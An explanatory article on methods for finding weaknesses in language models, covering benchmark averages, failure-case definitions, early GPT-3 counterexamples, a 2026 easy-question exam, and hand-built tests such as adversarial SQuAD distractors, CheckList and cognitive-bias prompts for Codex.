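# How Weaknesses in Language Models Are Found: From Hand-Picked Failures to Automated Breakdowns of Performance

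## What counts as a weakness of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The user's input is called the prompt, and it can be a question, a document or, in many recent models, a picture. The same model may write working software and then miscount the coffee mugs in a photograph. Nobody can yet tell from the program itself which tasks it will get wrong, so people have to test it. The search for weaknesses is testing to find where a particular model, called the target model, does badly. Buyers need the results to judge whether a model suits a job, and developers need them to decide what to train next.

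Most testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Users normally average the results into one score. Averaging makes models easy to rank but discards most of the information in the answers.

### What one score hides

MATH, a benchmark of competition-level mathematics problems, supplies the standard illustration. Didolkar, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Metacognitive Capabilities of LLMs*, tested GPT-4-0613, a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, and showed it worked examples of the skill that each question required. The model scored 54% overall. By topic, its results looked like this:

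| Topic in MATH | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Pre-algebra | 74.3% |
| Algebra | 73.1% |
| Probability | 58.0% |
| Number theory | 51.1% |
| Geometry | 41.8% |
| Pre-calculus | 33.7% |
| Intermediate algebra | 27.0% |

When the worked examples were instead chosen for their complexity, scores fell by between 1.5 and 7 points per topic and the order of the topics stayed the same, so the spread was not an artifact of one prompting method. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures to show how an average can hide a weak area.

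Similar gaps appear when questions are divided into narrower categories. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly answered 75.1% of MATH questions that required counting combinations and arrangements, but 49.1% of those that required using trigonometry to work out geometric relationships.

Both results come from older models, and MATH no longer separates the strong ones. Vals AI, an independent tester, has archived *MATH 500* (2026), its page for a 500-problem selection from the benchmark, with a top score of 96.4%. Current models are still uneven, though. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and the strictest score credits a group only when the model answers every variant correctly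 in all four tries. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5% on that measure, combining 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 69.9% on tasks that depend on seeing.

A buyer who relies on the average score can therefore pick the wrong model. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. The overall ranking followed accuracy in other subjects more closely than accuracy in science and mathematics. Someone who chose the top 50 models by overall score for reasoning-heavy work would miss roughly 22% of the models they would have chosen by science and mathematics scores.

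### Failure cases, failure modes and weaknesses

The smallest unit in this field is the failure case, a single input on which the target model gives a wrong or unacceptable output. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an automated search for failures, defines it formally. Let x be a prompt, f(x) the target model's output, and y\*(x) the reference answer, which the tester takes as correct. A verifier V compares the output with the reference answer and returns 1 if the output passes and 0 if it does not. The prompt x is a failure case when V(f(x), y\*(x)) = 0.

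Every term in that formula can be at fault, and only one of them is the target model. The verifier is often a language model too, known as a judge model, because a correct answer can take many wordings and a simple text comparison would miss most of them. Kelly and colleagues gave their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the question, the response and the reference answer, and asked for a yes or a no. When they had another company's model re-examine the failures, it flagged 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct or at least defensible. (The audit ran in one direction only; it could not catch wrong answers that the judge had let through.)

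Faulty test items were a much bigger problem. At one stage the team had 251 groups of questions that people could solve but at least one model had failed. A quality audit then removed 115 of them, nearly half, for faults such as an ambiguous picture, a wrong reference answer or a variant that had changed the task.

A failure mode is a pattern of failure cases that go wrong in the same way. Huang and colleagues stress that the pattern must reflect "*how* the model fails rather than merely *what* the input is about". For example, ten wrong answers to chemistry questions form a failure mode if the model dropped a unit conversion in all ten, but not just because they share a subject.

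A weakness is a describable kind of task or situation in which the target model does markedly worse than some stated standard. The standard matters because weakness is, as Zeng and colleagues put it, "inherently a relative concept". Their method produces a weakness profile, a list in ordinary language of the skills on which a model does badly, and the user chooses the accuracy below which a skill is listed. In the table above, the same GPT-4 model has one weak topic, intermediate algebra, if that threshold is 30%, three if it is 50%, and five out of seven if it is 60%.

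A fixed cutoff also treats hard and easy questions alike. Intermediate algebra is harder than pre-algebra for schoolchildren too, so the 47-point gap between them is unlikely to be due entirely to GPT-4. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results and call it the "hard-question confound". One remedy is to compare the model with other test-takers. Kelly and colleagues kept a group of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original version using only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad. Across their candidate questions, people did worst on the mathematical and rule-following ones and best on the visual ones, while the models showed the reverse order, so the models' weakness relative to people is in visual questions.

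### From a wrong answer to a fix

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) complain in *The Architecture of Errors* that analysts of model errors routinely confuse four things: the failures they observe, the categories they sort those failures into, the underlying modes, and the fixes.

Suppose a hotel chain runs a booking assistant built on a language model. A guest writes that she will arrive on 27 February 2028 and stay five nights, and asks when she has to check out. The assistant tells her 4 March, but the correct date is 3 March because 2028 is a leap year. That reply is an observed failure, an event that anyone can look up in the chain's records. Suppose also that the records hold forty more like it.

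One analyst files the forty-one replies under "date errors". Another puts them under a broader heading, "arithmetic errors", along with some incorrect room totals. A manager calls them "booking errors". All three categories can be observed and counted, and the number of categories the chain ends up with depends on how finely its staff decided to sort.

The cause of the errors is a separate question. The model may give February 28 days in every year, or it may lose count whenever a stay runs past the end of a month. More testing can favour one explanation over the other. For five nights from 28 April, a model with only the leap-year fault will correctly answer 3 May, while one that loses count at month ends may well get it wrong. But Arbuzov and colleagues hold that nobody can measure the underlying modes directly. Researchers' categories only approximate these modes, with an error nobody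 has measured. This caution applies especially to automated tools, because a "failure mode" that a tool reports is a group of failures that looked alike, and their common cause is an inference.

Finally, the chain's engineers let the assistant run a short Python program for any calculation with dates, and the check-out dates are now correct. The program would have fixed either fault, so the engineers still can't tell which one the model had. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that a Python interpreter can remove calculation errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, list handling and dates all at once, which is why they expect a list of fixes to be shorter than a list of error categories. An interpreter will not help when the model misreads the question. If the guest had written "until the fifth" and the assistant took that to mean five nights, the program would calculate the check-out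 date from the wrong length of stay. They cite a similar published case, in which having a model write code for its calculations raised accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with awkwardly large numbers, from 20.1% to 61.5%, and the remaining errors were errors of comprehension.

### Sorting failures by machine

A person can read forty-one replies, but for forty thousand, researchers usually use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, produced by a model trained so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A clustering algorithm then groups neighbouring points, and a language model reads some of the texts in each group and writes a label for it.

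The groups depend on which text is embedded. If the chain embeds its guests' questions, the check-out failure will probably be grouped with other questions about stays, regardless of how the assistant answered them. Huang and colleagues therefore add a short description of the mistake to each question before embedding it, so that similar failures can be grouped together even when their subjects differ. Zeng and colleagues want to group skills, so they have a language model describe the skill that each test item requires and embed that description.

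### Three ways to divide performance

A component here is one of the parts into which people divide measured performance: a skill, a concept or a type of error. Engineers also use the word for a layer of the network or a module of the software around it, but that is a different meaning. Researchers have divided performance in three ways.

Most often they divide by what the input requires, as with the topics of MATH and the narrower skills in *EvalTree*. The check-out question would count towards a skill such as "adding days to a date", along with every other item that needs that skill. The component's score is the model's accuracy on those items.

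Bohacek and colleagues group inputs by what is active inside the model while it processes them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features out of thousands, many of which researchers can label with a concept. One label in their results is "Historical date and time period formatting". Usefully, the categories come from the model and depend less on a researcher's idea of how to divide the subject. An active feature doesn't prove that the model is competent, so they judge success or failure by the benchmark's scores.

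One can also group failures by how the answer went wrong, such as when the model miscounted, misread the question or invented a fact. Kelly and colleagues had a judge model assign a cause to the wrong answers of 18 models and traced 73% of them to errors in visual perception. A type of error applies only to wrong answers, so it has a share of the failures but no success rate, unlike a skill or internal concept, which applies to every test item. The 73% is therefore a share of the roughly 9% of responses that were wrong, not the chance that a model misjudges a picture.

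### Finding a weakness and measuring how common it is

Finding a failure also does not show how often it occurs. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, explain this with ordinary software. Suppose a tester finds a combination of altitude, descent rate and nearby terrain at which an aircraft's warning system sounds too late. This proves that the fault exists, but a certifying authority also needs to know how often aircraft meet those conditions, which the example does not show. Estimating that requires drawing inputs in the proportions in which they occur in use, and a fault that affects one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs to appear even once.

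The same is true of the hotel chain. If its assistant ignores leap years, it will give the wrong check-out date for three-night stays that begin on 26, 27 or 28 February of a leap year. That is three arrival days in every four years, or about one booking in 487 if guests book three-night stays evenly through the calendar. A tester who suspects the fault and writes only leap-year questions can make the assistant fail every time.

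A tester reports a discovery rate, the share of tests in a search that the target model fails. This rate reflects the search at least as much as the model. Huang and colleagues ran three search methods against the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the same benchmark, MMLU. The model failed 46% of the tests with a method called PAIR, 67% with AutoDetect and 86% with their own method. The scores in *Humanity's First Exam* need similar care, because it includes only questions that at least one model in a trial panel had failed.

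The frequency is harder to estimate for a language model than for an aircraft system. Ray and Thakkar assume that the tester knows, or can estimate, the distribution of inputs in use. Companies that run chatbots have records of what people ask, but outsiders mostly have to guess.

### A short history, to be checked

Bohacek and colleagues write that work on the weaknesses of language models "has evolved from anecdotal analysis to more systematic frameworks" that break performance into specific components. They count HarmBench and garak, two standardised sets of tests for harmful behaviour from 2024, among the first such frameworks. They then list AutoDetect, also from 2024, in which language models write and mark the tests, and *EvalTree*, which sorts the items of an existing benchmark into a tree of skills.

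Readers can check two parts of this account against the dates and designs of earlier work: that anecdotes came before systematic tests, and that researchers first divided performance into components in tests for harm.

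## Hand-picked failures and what became of them, 2020 to 2026

In the early 2020s, much of the public argument about language models relied on single examples. Researchers had been designing test suites by hand since 2017, but a silly answer that fits in one sentence spreads more widely than test suite results.

### GPT-3 and the glass of juice

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model that continued whatever text the user typed. That August, Gary Marcus, who then ran an AI company, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, printed six of its bad continuations in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), an article for MIT Technology Review. In one story, you absent-mindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice, can't smell it because you have a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a dining table was wider than a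 doorway, and GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, a lawyer's trousers were stained, and GPT-3 had the lawyer wear a bathing suit to court.

Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". They argued that it wrote that the drinker died because phrases like "You are now dead" often follow phrases like "So you drink it".

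They also published all 157 of their tests, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They judged that GPT-3 succeeded in 71, failed in 70 and gave a flawed answer in 16, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard. They had also tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those it handled well without recording how many.

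The results also depended on the settings. They ran most prompts twice, once at "temperature 0", where the model always takes the continuation it rates most probable, and once with some randomness. In GPT-3's continuation of one story, the door was sawed in half at temperature 0. With randomness, the host took the table apart instead, which they marked as a success. Its continuation of a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette was sensible at temperature 0 and absurd with randomness. The article printed only the failed continuations.

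The log contains better evidence for Marcus and Davis's explanation than the article does. At temperature 0, they also ran the juice story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and each time GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital. They marked these three answers as successes. But all four versions ended badly, which suggests that GPT-3 was following the pattern of the story regardless of what the person drank, and that the three right answers and the wrong one had the same cause.

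### Changing the prompt

When GPT-3 failed at a task, its defenders usually blamed the prompt. Arram Sabeti wrote in *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post about prompts for fiction, that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". Prompts certainly affected GPT-3's performance. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) reported that the model often scored less than half as well with only a description of the task as with many solved examples.

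Marcus had earlier published similar failures by GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes trying the same examples on GPT-3. The prompt set up a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who answers correctly "even though sometimes your questions are silly", and GPT-3 handled every example well. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whose page *GPT-3* collects experiments and advice on prompts, had already done the same more thoroughly, with the same result. The failures were therefore not permanent, but because both the model and the prompt had changed, the reruns don't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

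Marcus and Davis themselves supplied a clearer case, the grape juice example. They told GPT-3 that some actions have serious consequences while others are fine, and asked it to choose between "dangerous" and "safe". It correctly chose "safe", though a random guess would be right half the time. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

So the two sides were defending different claims, and both can be true of the same model. Sabeti argued that the model may be able to do a task even when it has just failed, and one success with a better prompt supports this. One failure with an ordinary prompt supports Marcus and Davis's claim that a user cannot count on the model to do the task.

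### Retesting old failures

In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave six of the article's failed prompts to that year's GPT-3. He judged four of the answers right, one wrong and one doubtful. Davis and Marcus (2022) responded in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* by rerunning 80 of their prompts on the new version, including those that GPT-3 had passed in 2020. It succeeded on half, against 45% in 2020, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a set this small. They found the new version less prone to bizarre tangents, but it answered five when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, a question the 2020 version had correctly answered with seven.

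Davis and Marcus pointed out that retesting only old failures can reveal improvement but not deterioration. Such retests can also overstate improvement, because when a model's answers vary from run to run, some prompts that failed once will succeed the next time even if nobody has changed the model.

Critics' collections could be skewed toward failures. Davis described the examples in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and left out about ten right answers to variations on a single story. The examples did little to resolve the disagreement between the two sides. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) recalled an email exchange in which Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were mostly more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and he and Alexander by its abilities.

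### Nonsense questions

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had published his own examples in *The Economist* that June. He and a friend asked GPT-3 questions with no sensible answer. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered October 2016. They also asked when Egypt had crossed the bridge, and it answered 2017. Alexander singled out the second answer in his note on the dispute, *Douglas Hofstadter*. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 had no concepts behind its words, and no idea that it had no idea what it was saying.

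A LessWrong post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, responded with a new prompt that told the model to answer "yo be real" if a question was nonsense, and the model did so. In another demonstration, an instruction to reply "Nonsense" led the model to give that answer to the bridge question.

Readers of the post then tried the prompt on their own questions. In one run GPT-3 rightly rejected "How can a poppycock reveal its inner confabulation?", but it also rejected a question about President Warren Harding's great-grandparents, as though "nonsense" meant "I don't know". A second reader, using different settings, got more sensible replies to many of the same questions and marked "40 chromosomes" for the ginkgo tree as correct. The first reader later found a source showing that the tree has 24, so a gap in the second reader's own knowledge had let a wrong answer through.

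One commenter defended Hofstadter by arguing that people rarely ask nonsense questions, so a model should start by assuming that a question makes sense, and only a model that understands bridges and countries will find enough evidence to conclude otherwise. The new prompt includes a warning that nonsense is coming, which makes the task far easier. The commenter guessed that the starting probability of nonsense was about 1 in 10,000 without the warning and 1 in 3 with it. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense, the model needs evidence that is about 40,000 times more likely to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one without the warning, but only 8 times more likely with it. Crude clues, such as words from unrelated subjects in one sentence, might be enough to provide that factor of 8. The figures are guesses, but the argument shows why a prompt that removes a failure may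 have changed the test.

By the end of 2022, one commenter reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's new chatbot, could handle a set of these questions without a special prompt. Hofstadter also revised his view of AI, as *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* reports from a 2023 interview.

### Letters and decimals

Two more examples spread in 2024, after chatbots had replaced GPT-3's raw continuations. Leading models often told users that "strawberry" contains two r's instead of three, and that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. That July, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used the phrase "jagged intelligence" for models that solve hard problems but fail at very simple ones. The paper on Automated Capability Discovery, a later method in which one model writes tests for another, cites the strawberry case.

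Each example prompted a guess at the cause. With "strawberry", the cause may be that software splits a prompt into tokens, which can be several letters long, before the model processes it, so the model never receives the word as ten separate letters. With decimals, the model may have been following other uses of the dot, such as software versions, where 9.11 comes after 9.9. Both guesses can be tested. If tokens are the cause, typing the letters with spaces between them should help. Telling the model that the figures are lengths in metres should help if it is treating them as version numbers.

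### What one example can prove

One genuine failure case is enough to refute a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake. For some uses, a buyer only needs to know that the mistake is possible.

A single example of a failure does not show how often it happens, and social media can make a rare failure look common. Suppose a model fails one prompt in 10,000. If 50,000 people each try one prompt, the chance that at least one of them sees a failure is over 99%, and that is the conversation other people will read. A single example also does not show how far the failure extends. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may count the s's in "Mississippi" correctly, or it may miscount letters in most words.

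A developer can also fix a famous example without fixing the weakness behind it. A model can learn that "strawberry" has three r's, for example, and remain as bad as before at counting letters. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, describes a suspected case. GPT-3 had once answered a question about a supposed correlation with Donald Trump's tweets by rambling about the prices of corn and krill. When the post's author repeated the question, GPT-3 replied every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The model might have improved generally, and testing that would have required new questions of the same kind.

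Hand-picked examples are still useful. They take few resources to find. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so they tested it through a colleague who had it. An ordinary user with an odd question can find a fault that no benchmark covers. A good example also suggests a hypothesis specific enough to test, as the juice and strawberry examples did.

### From examples to a measurement

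*Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, began with widely shared posts from X and Reddit that showed models making elementary mistakes. The team expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, grouped by 23 narrow abilities. Then they wrote new questions, so that no model could have learned the answers from the internet.

In May and June 2026 they tried each candidate question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The question also had to be easy to explain, easy for a person without special knowledge, and high in "shock value", meaning that a failure had to look absurd for so capable a system. These criteria left 321 questions.

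They then wrote four variants of each, changing names, the order of clauses or the picture while keeping the same task. In one family the pictures show coloured lettering, and the prompts ask for the colours of the second letters, the third letters, the vowels or the second consonants. At least one of the seven models now on the panel had to get each variant wrong. The team dropped six questions for which it could not write four such variants. The tests on people and the quality audit then cut 315 families to 136. Finally, the team removed one variant from each family, leaving four prompts per family and 544 in total.

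Each model answers every prompt six times, without tools. If c of the six answers are right, the single-try score is c/6. The consistency score is the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right, which is C(c,4)/C(6,4), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A model that is right five times out of six scores 83% on a single try but 33% (5/15) for consistency. The strictest score requires all sixteen answers in a family to be right, four for each of its four prompts, and is the product of the four consistency scores. A more lenient score requires only one of the sixteen to be right.

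| Model | Single try | At least once in 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 100% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 100% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |

These five models were the best of the 18 in the main comparison, and they average 85.8% on the strictest score. The weakest of the 18, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, scored 98.8% when one correct attempt was enough and 18.6% when every attempt had to be correct. The old dispute about GPT-3 was about this same difference, since Sabeti was discussing what a model can do on some attempt, while Marcus and Davis were discussing what it will do on every attempt.

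When one of the top 12 models failed a prompt, it usually passed the other three in the same family. Among these models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt. Models from different companies often fail the same prompt, however. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while few failed the other three.

These results don't show that people are more dependable than models, because nobody has tested people over sixteen attempts. On the original questions of the 136 families, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, and 12 of the 18 models did better than that on a single try across all the prompts. The selection also favoured people, since a question was kept only if most people had solved it and at least one model had failed it.

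### What the exam implies for the old examples

The exam still includes the tasks behind the 2024 examples, as questions about editing strings of letters and comparing quantities. These are in its mathematical and rule-following group, where GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% on the strictest measure at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its low setting, where it writes far less reasoning before answering. The group covers much more than letters and decimals, but the drop suggests that for many of these tasks, models have learned to work around the weakness when they can reason at length. The weakness may return when a user picks a faster, cheaper setting.

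Hofstadter's kind of error also persists on a small scale. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of an altered puzzle or accepted a false premise. People can make this kind of error too. When the team asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

Errors in visual perception are the largest group, at 73% of wrong answers, and have little to do with the famous examples. Most are misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). The share is high partly because 58% of the exam's prompts include a picture. But more reasoning hardly reduces these errors, since moving Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort added 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and only 3 on visual ones.

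Selecting questions that models have failed lowers the scores, so a 14% shortfall on the exam does not mean a 14% failure rate in everyday use. It also exaggerates how much models have improved since those on the panel, for the same reason that Alexander's retest exaggerated progress. GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scores 51.7% on the strictest measure and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 92.4%, partly because the team kept questions that the panel had failed.

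Comparisons among the 18 newer models are fairer, since 16 of them came out after the team had finished collecting questions. But six of the seven panel models came from Google and Anthropic. If new models share weaknesses with their predecessors, the exam may be slightly harder for those two companies' models than for OpenAI's, which hold three of the top four places. A weakness that first appeared in the newer models, like GPT-3's sudden trouble with the frogs, would show up only by luck, because the team chose every question for having stumped an older model.

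## Tests designed by hand around a suspected weakness, 2017 to 2022

Researchers who suspect a particular weakness can test for it without waiting for a striking example, by writing many inputs that should expose it and counting how often the model fails.

### A sentence that resembles the answer

In 2017, SQuAD was a standard reading test, with 107,785 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. Every answer is a phrase in the paragraph, and systems get an F1 score from 0 to 100, with partial credit for phrases that overlap with the right answer. The best system scored 84.7, while people scored 91.2. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that these systems mostly matched words in the question with words in the paragraph. If so, adding a sentence that shared words with the question but didn't answer it should mislead them.

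They produced such sentences largely by rule. For the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their program changed "ABC" to "NBC" and "domestic" to "foreign", took "Central Park" from a list of stock false answers, and produced the statement "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and threw out any sentences that contradicted the right answer. They then added each remaining sentence to the end of its paragraph, without changing the right answer.

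The average score of 16 published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4 when Jia and Liang used whichever of up to five versions of the added sentence hurt each model most. With a version picked at random, the models averaged about 47, while people lost only 3.4 points. The errors were also consistent with the suspected weakness. When the added sentence turned a right answer into a wrong one, the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely took the wrong answer from that sentence 96.6% of the time.

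Retraining one model on such sentences raised its score on the altered paragraphs from 34.8 to 70.4. Jia and Liang then moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph and changed the stock answers. On this version the retrained model scored 39.2, only slightly better than the original model's 34.3. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence of a paragraph and a few stock answers.

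Distractions still affect some recent models. *DAGGER* (2026) describes a test that adds irrelevant quantities to mathematics problems. These additions lowered the scores of models trained to reason at length by 14.2 to 19.9 points. The best performer was a small open model, Qwen 3-8B, so the result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

### The CheckList grid

Jia and Liang had tested one suspected weakness on one task. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method for testing many suspected weaknesses. It is based on behavioural testing in software engineering, where testers check what a program does with its inputs and ignore how it works inside. CheckList is a grid with a capability in each row and a type of test in each column. The tester tries to write tests for every cell that makes sense for the task.

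"Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList" suggests testing ten capabilities first: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, names of people and places, fairness, the order of events, negation, who a pronoun refers to, who did what to whom, and logical consistency. It also recommends that testers add others that matter for their own task.

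A minimum functionality test is a set of simple inputs with known answers. A sentiment classifier, for example, should label "This was a good flight" positive. In an invariance test, the tester makes a change that should not matter, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline, and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional expectation test, the tester makes a change with a predictable effect. If the tester adds "You are lame" to the tweet, its sentiment score should not go up.

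The Canada and "lame" tests only compare two outputs of the same model, so testers don't need reference answers and can use real tweets that nobody has labelled. But a model that calls every tweet neutral would pass both tests, so a row also needs some minimum functionality tests.

Testers write templates to produce many inputs quickly. "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" produces a sentence for every combination of the listed words, such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the service". Five negations, ten verbs and twenty things would produce 1,000 sentences. CheckList's software also uses a language model to suggest words for a gap, and the tester sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral lists.

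### One row, three commercial products

In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues ran their tests on the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling. These are the failure rates for the vocabulary row:

| Type of test | Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian" | 0.0% | 7.6% | 4.8% |
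| Minimum functionality | Plainly positive or negative sentences | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Invariance | Swap one neutral word for another | 9.4% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| Directional expectation | Add a compliment; the score should not fall | 12.6% | 12.4% | 1.4% |
| Directional expectation | Add an insult; the score should not rise | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

In the last three tests, only changes of more than 0.1 in the model's score counted as failures. Google's service had trouble mainly with insults and Microsoft's with compliments.

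The three services did worse on negation. Google's failed on 54.2% of sentences like "The food is not poor", Amazon's on 29.4% and Microsoft's on 18.8%. When the negation came at the end, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", all three failed at least 90% of the time.

Benchmarks had not exposed such problems. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested BERT, an openly available language model, after it had been trained on a benchmark of film reviews. BERT was right on 91.5% of the benchmark's items that contained a negation but failed 84.8% of sentences like the one about the plane. Many film reviews presumably contain other clues to the writer's opinion, which the template leaves out.

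They found comparable gaps in other tasks. One version of BERT scored 93.2 on SQuAD, above the human score that Jia and Liang had cited. When told "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, it wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. With the sexes reversed, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. For "secretary", it wrongly chose the man 4.0% of the time and the woman 60.5%. The model's errors therefore reflected stereotypes about the jobs as well as trouble with negation.

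The failure rates depend on the templates, and some tests did not suit every model. For example, BERT failed 98.4% of the cases in a test of negated neutral sentences such as "This aircraft is not private", but its training data had only positive and negative labels.

### Does the grid help people find more?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested CheckList with users in two ways. They first spent about five hours with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which already had its own benchmarks for problems such as negation. The team thought of roughly 30 tests, and there was time to build about 20. The tests revealed many bugs the team hadn't known about. Some of the tests covered cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and the implied complaint in "I wish it was good". However, the session had no comparison group, and the researchers helped build the tests.

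For a controlled comparison, they gave 18 people with some training in language processing two hours to test a BERT model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. One third had no further help, one third received the list of capabilities, and one third received both the list and the template tools. Everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests. The averages per person were:

| | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
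|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Inputs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasise that people with the full set of tools found almost three times as many bugs as unaided testers, but most of that gain came with the list alone. The templates multiplied the inputs per test by about 40 and added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of six. So the unaided testers mainly lacked ideas about where to look. Participants rated the severity of their own bugs, but a new person who re-rated them reached nearly the same totals.

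### CheckList's place in the history

CheckList, by Ribeiro and colleagues, won best overall paper at the 2020 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It also contradicts Bohacek and colleagues' history of the field, since it divided performance into components four years before the harm tests HarmBench and garak, and only fairness among its ten suggested capabilities has much to do with harm. Anecdotes did not come first either, since Jia and Liang's experiment was three years before the arguments about GPT-3.

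The later date is defensible if only models that generate open-ended text count, because CheckList was first used on models that chose a label or picked out a phrase. But the idea of scoring each capability separately applies directly to text-generating models too, and it wasn't entirely new in 2020. Jia and Liang cite a 2009 study in which programs that analyse grammar looked very accurate overall but did poorly on one type of sentence structure. AdaTest, CheckList's 2022 successor, kept the test suites but had a language model suggest the tests.

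Negation remains difficult for language models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a test, much like a directional expectation test, of whether a model changes its answer when the prompt is negated. Models changed their answers in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were among the models that often repeated their original answer.

### From a human bias to a faulty program

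CheckList's rows come from linguistics. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, took their ideas about what might go wrong from psychology, specifically from cognitive biases, which are systematic ways in which people depart from rational judgement. They mainly studied Codex, an OpenAI model that completed computer programs, and repeated several experiments on CodeGen, a similar model from Salesforce.

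They start with a known human bias and derive from it a failure that the model might share. They then alter ordinary prompts in a way that should trigger this failure without changing the task. Finally, they check whether accuracy drops and whether the wrong outputs show the pattern that the suspected failure would produce.

One example is the framing effect, in which people choose differently between equivalent options when the wording changes. They prefer saving 200 lives for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, but prefer a two-in-three chance of losing all 600 to losing 400 for certain. Jones and Steinhardt interpret this broadly to mean that irrelevant features of a question can sway the answer, so they guessed that Codex might build its solution from irrelevant parts of the prompt.

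For ordinary prompts they used HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. A solution counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Before each problem they placed the start of an unrelated function, followed by one line of code that would not solve the problem. If Codex relied on irrelevant material, that line should appear in its answer.

| Planted line | Correct without it | Correct with it | Line in output without planting | Line in output with planting |
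|---|---|---|---|---|
| `raise NotImplementedError` | 32.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 91.7% |
| `pass` | 32.9% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 92.7% |
| `assert False` | 32.9% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 92.7% |
| `return False` | 32.9% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 65.6% |
| `print("Hello world!")` | 32.9% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 62.2% |

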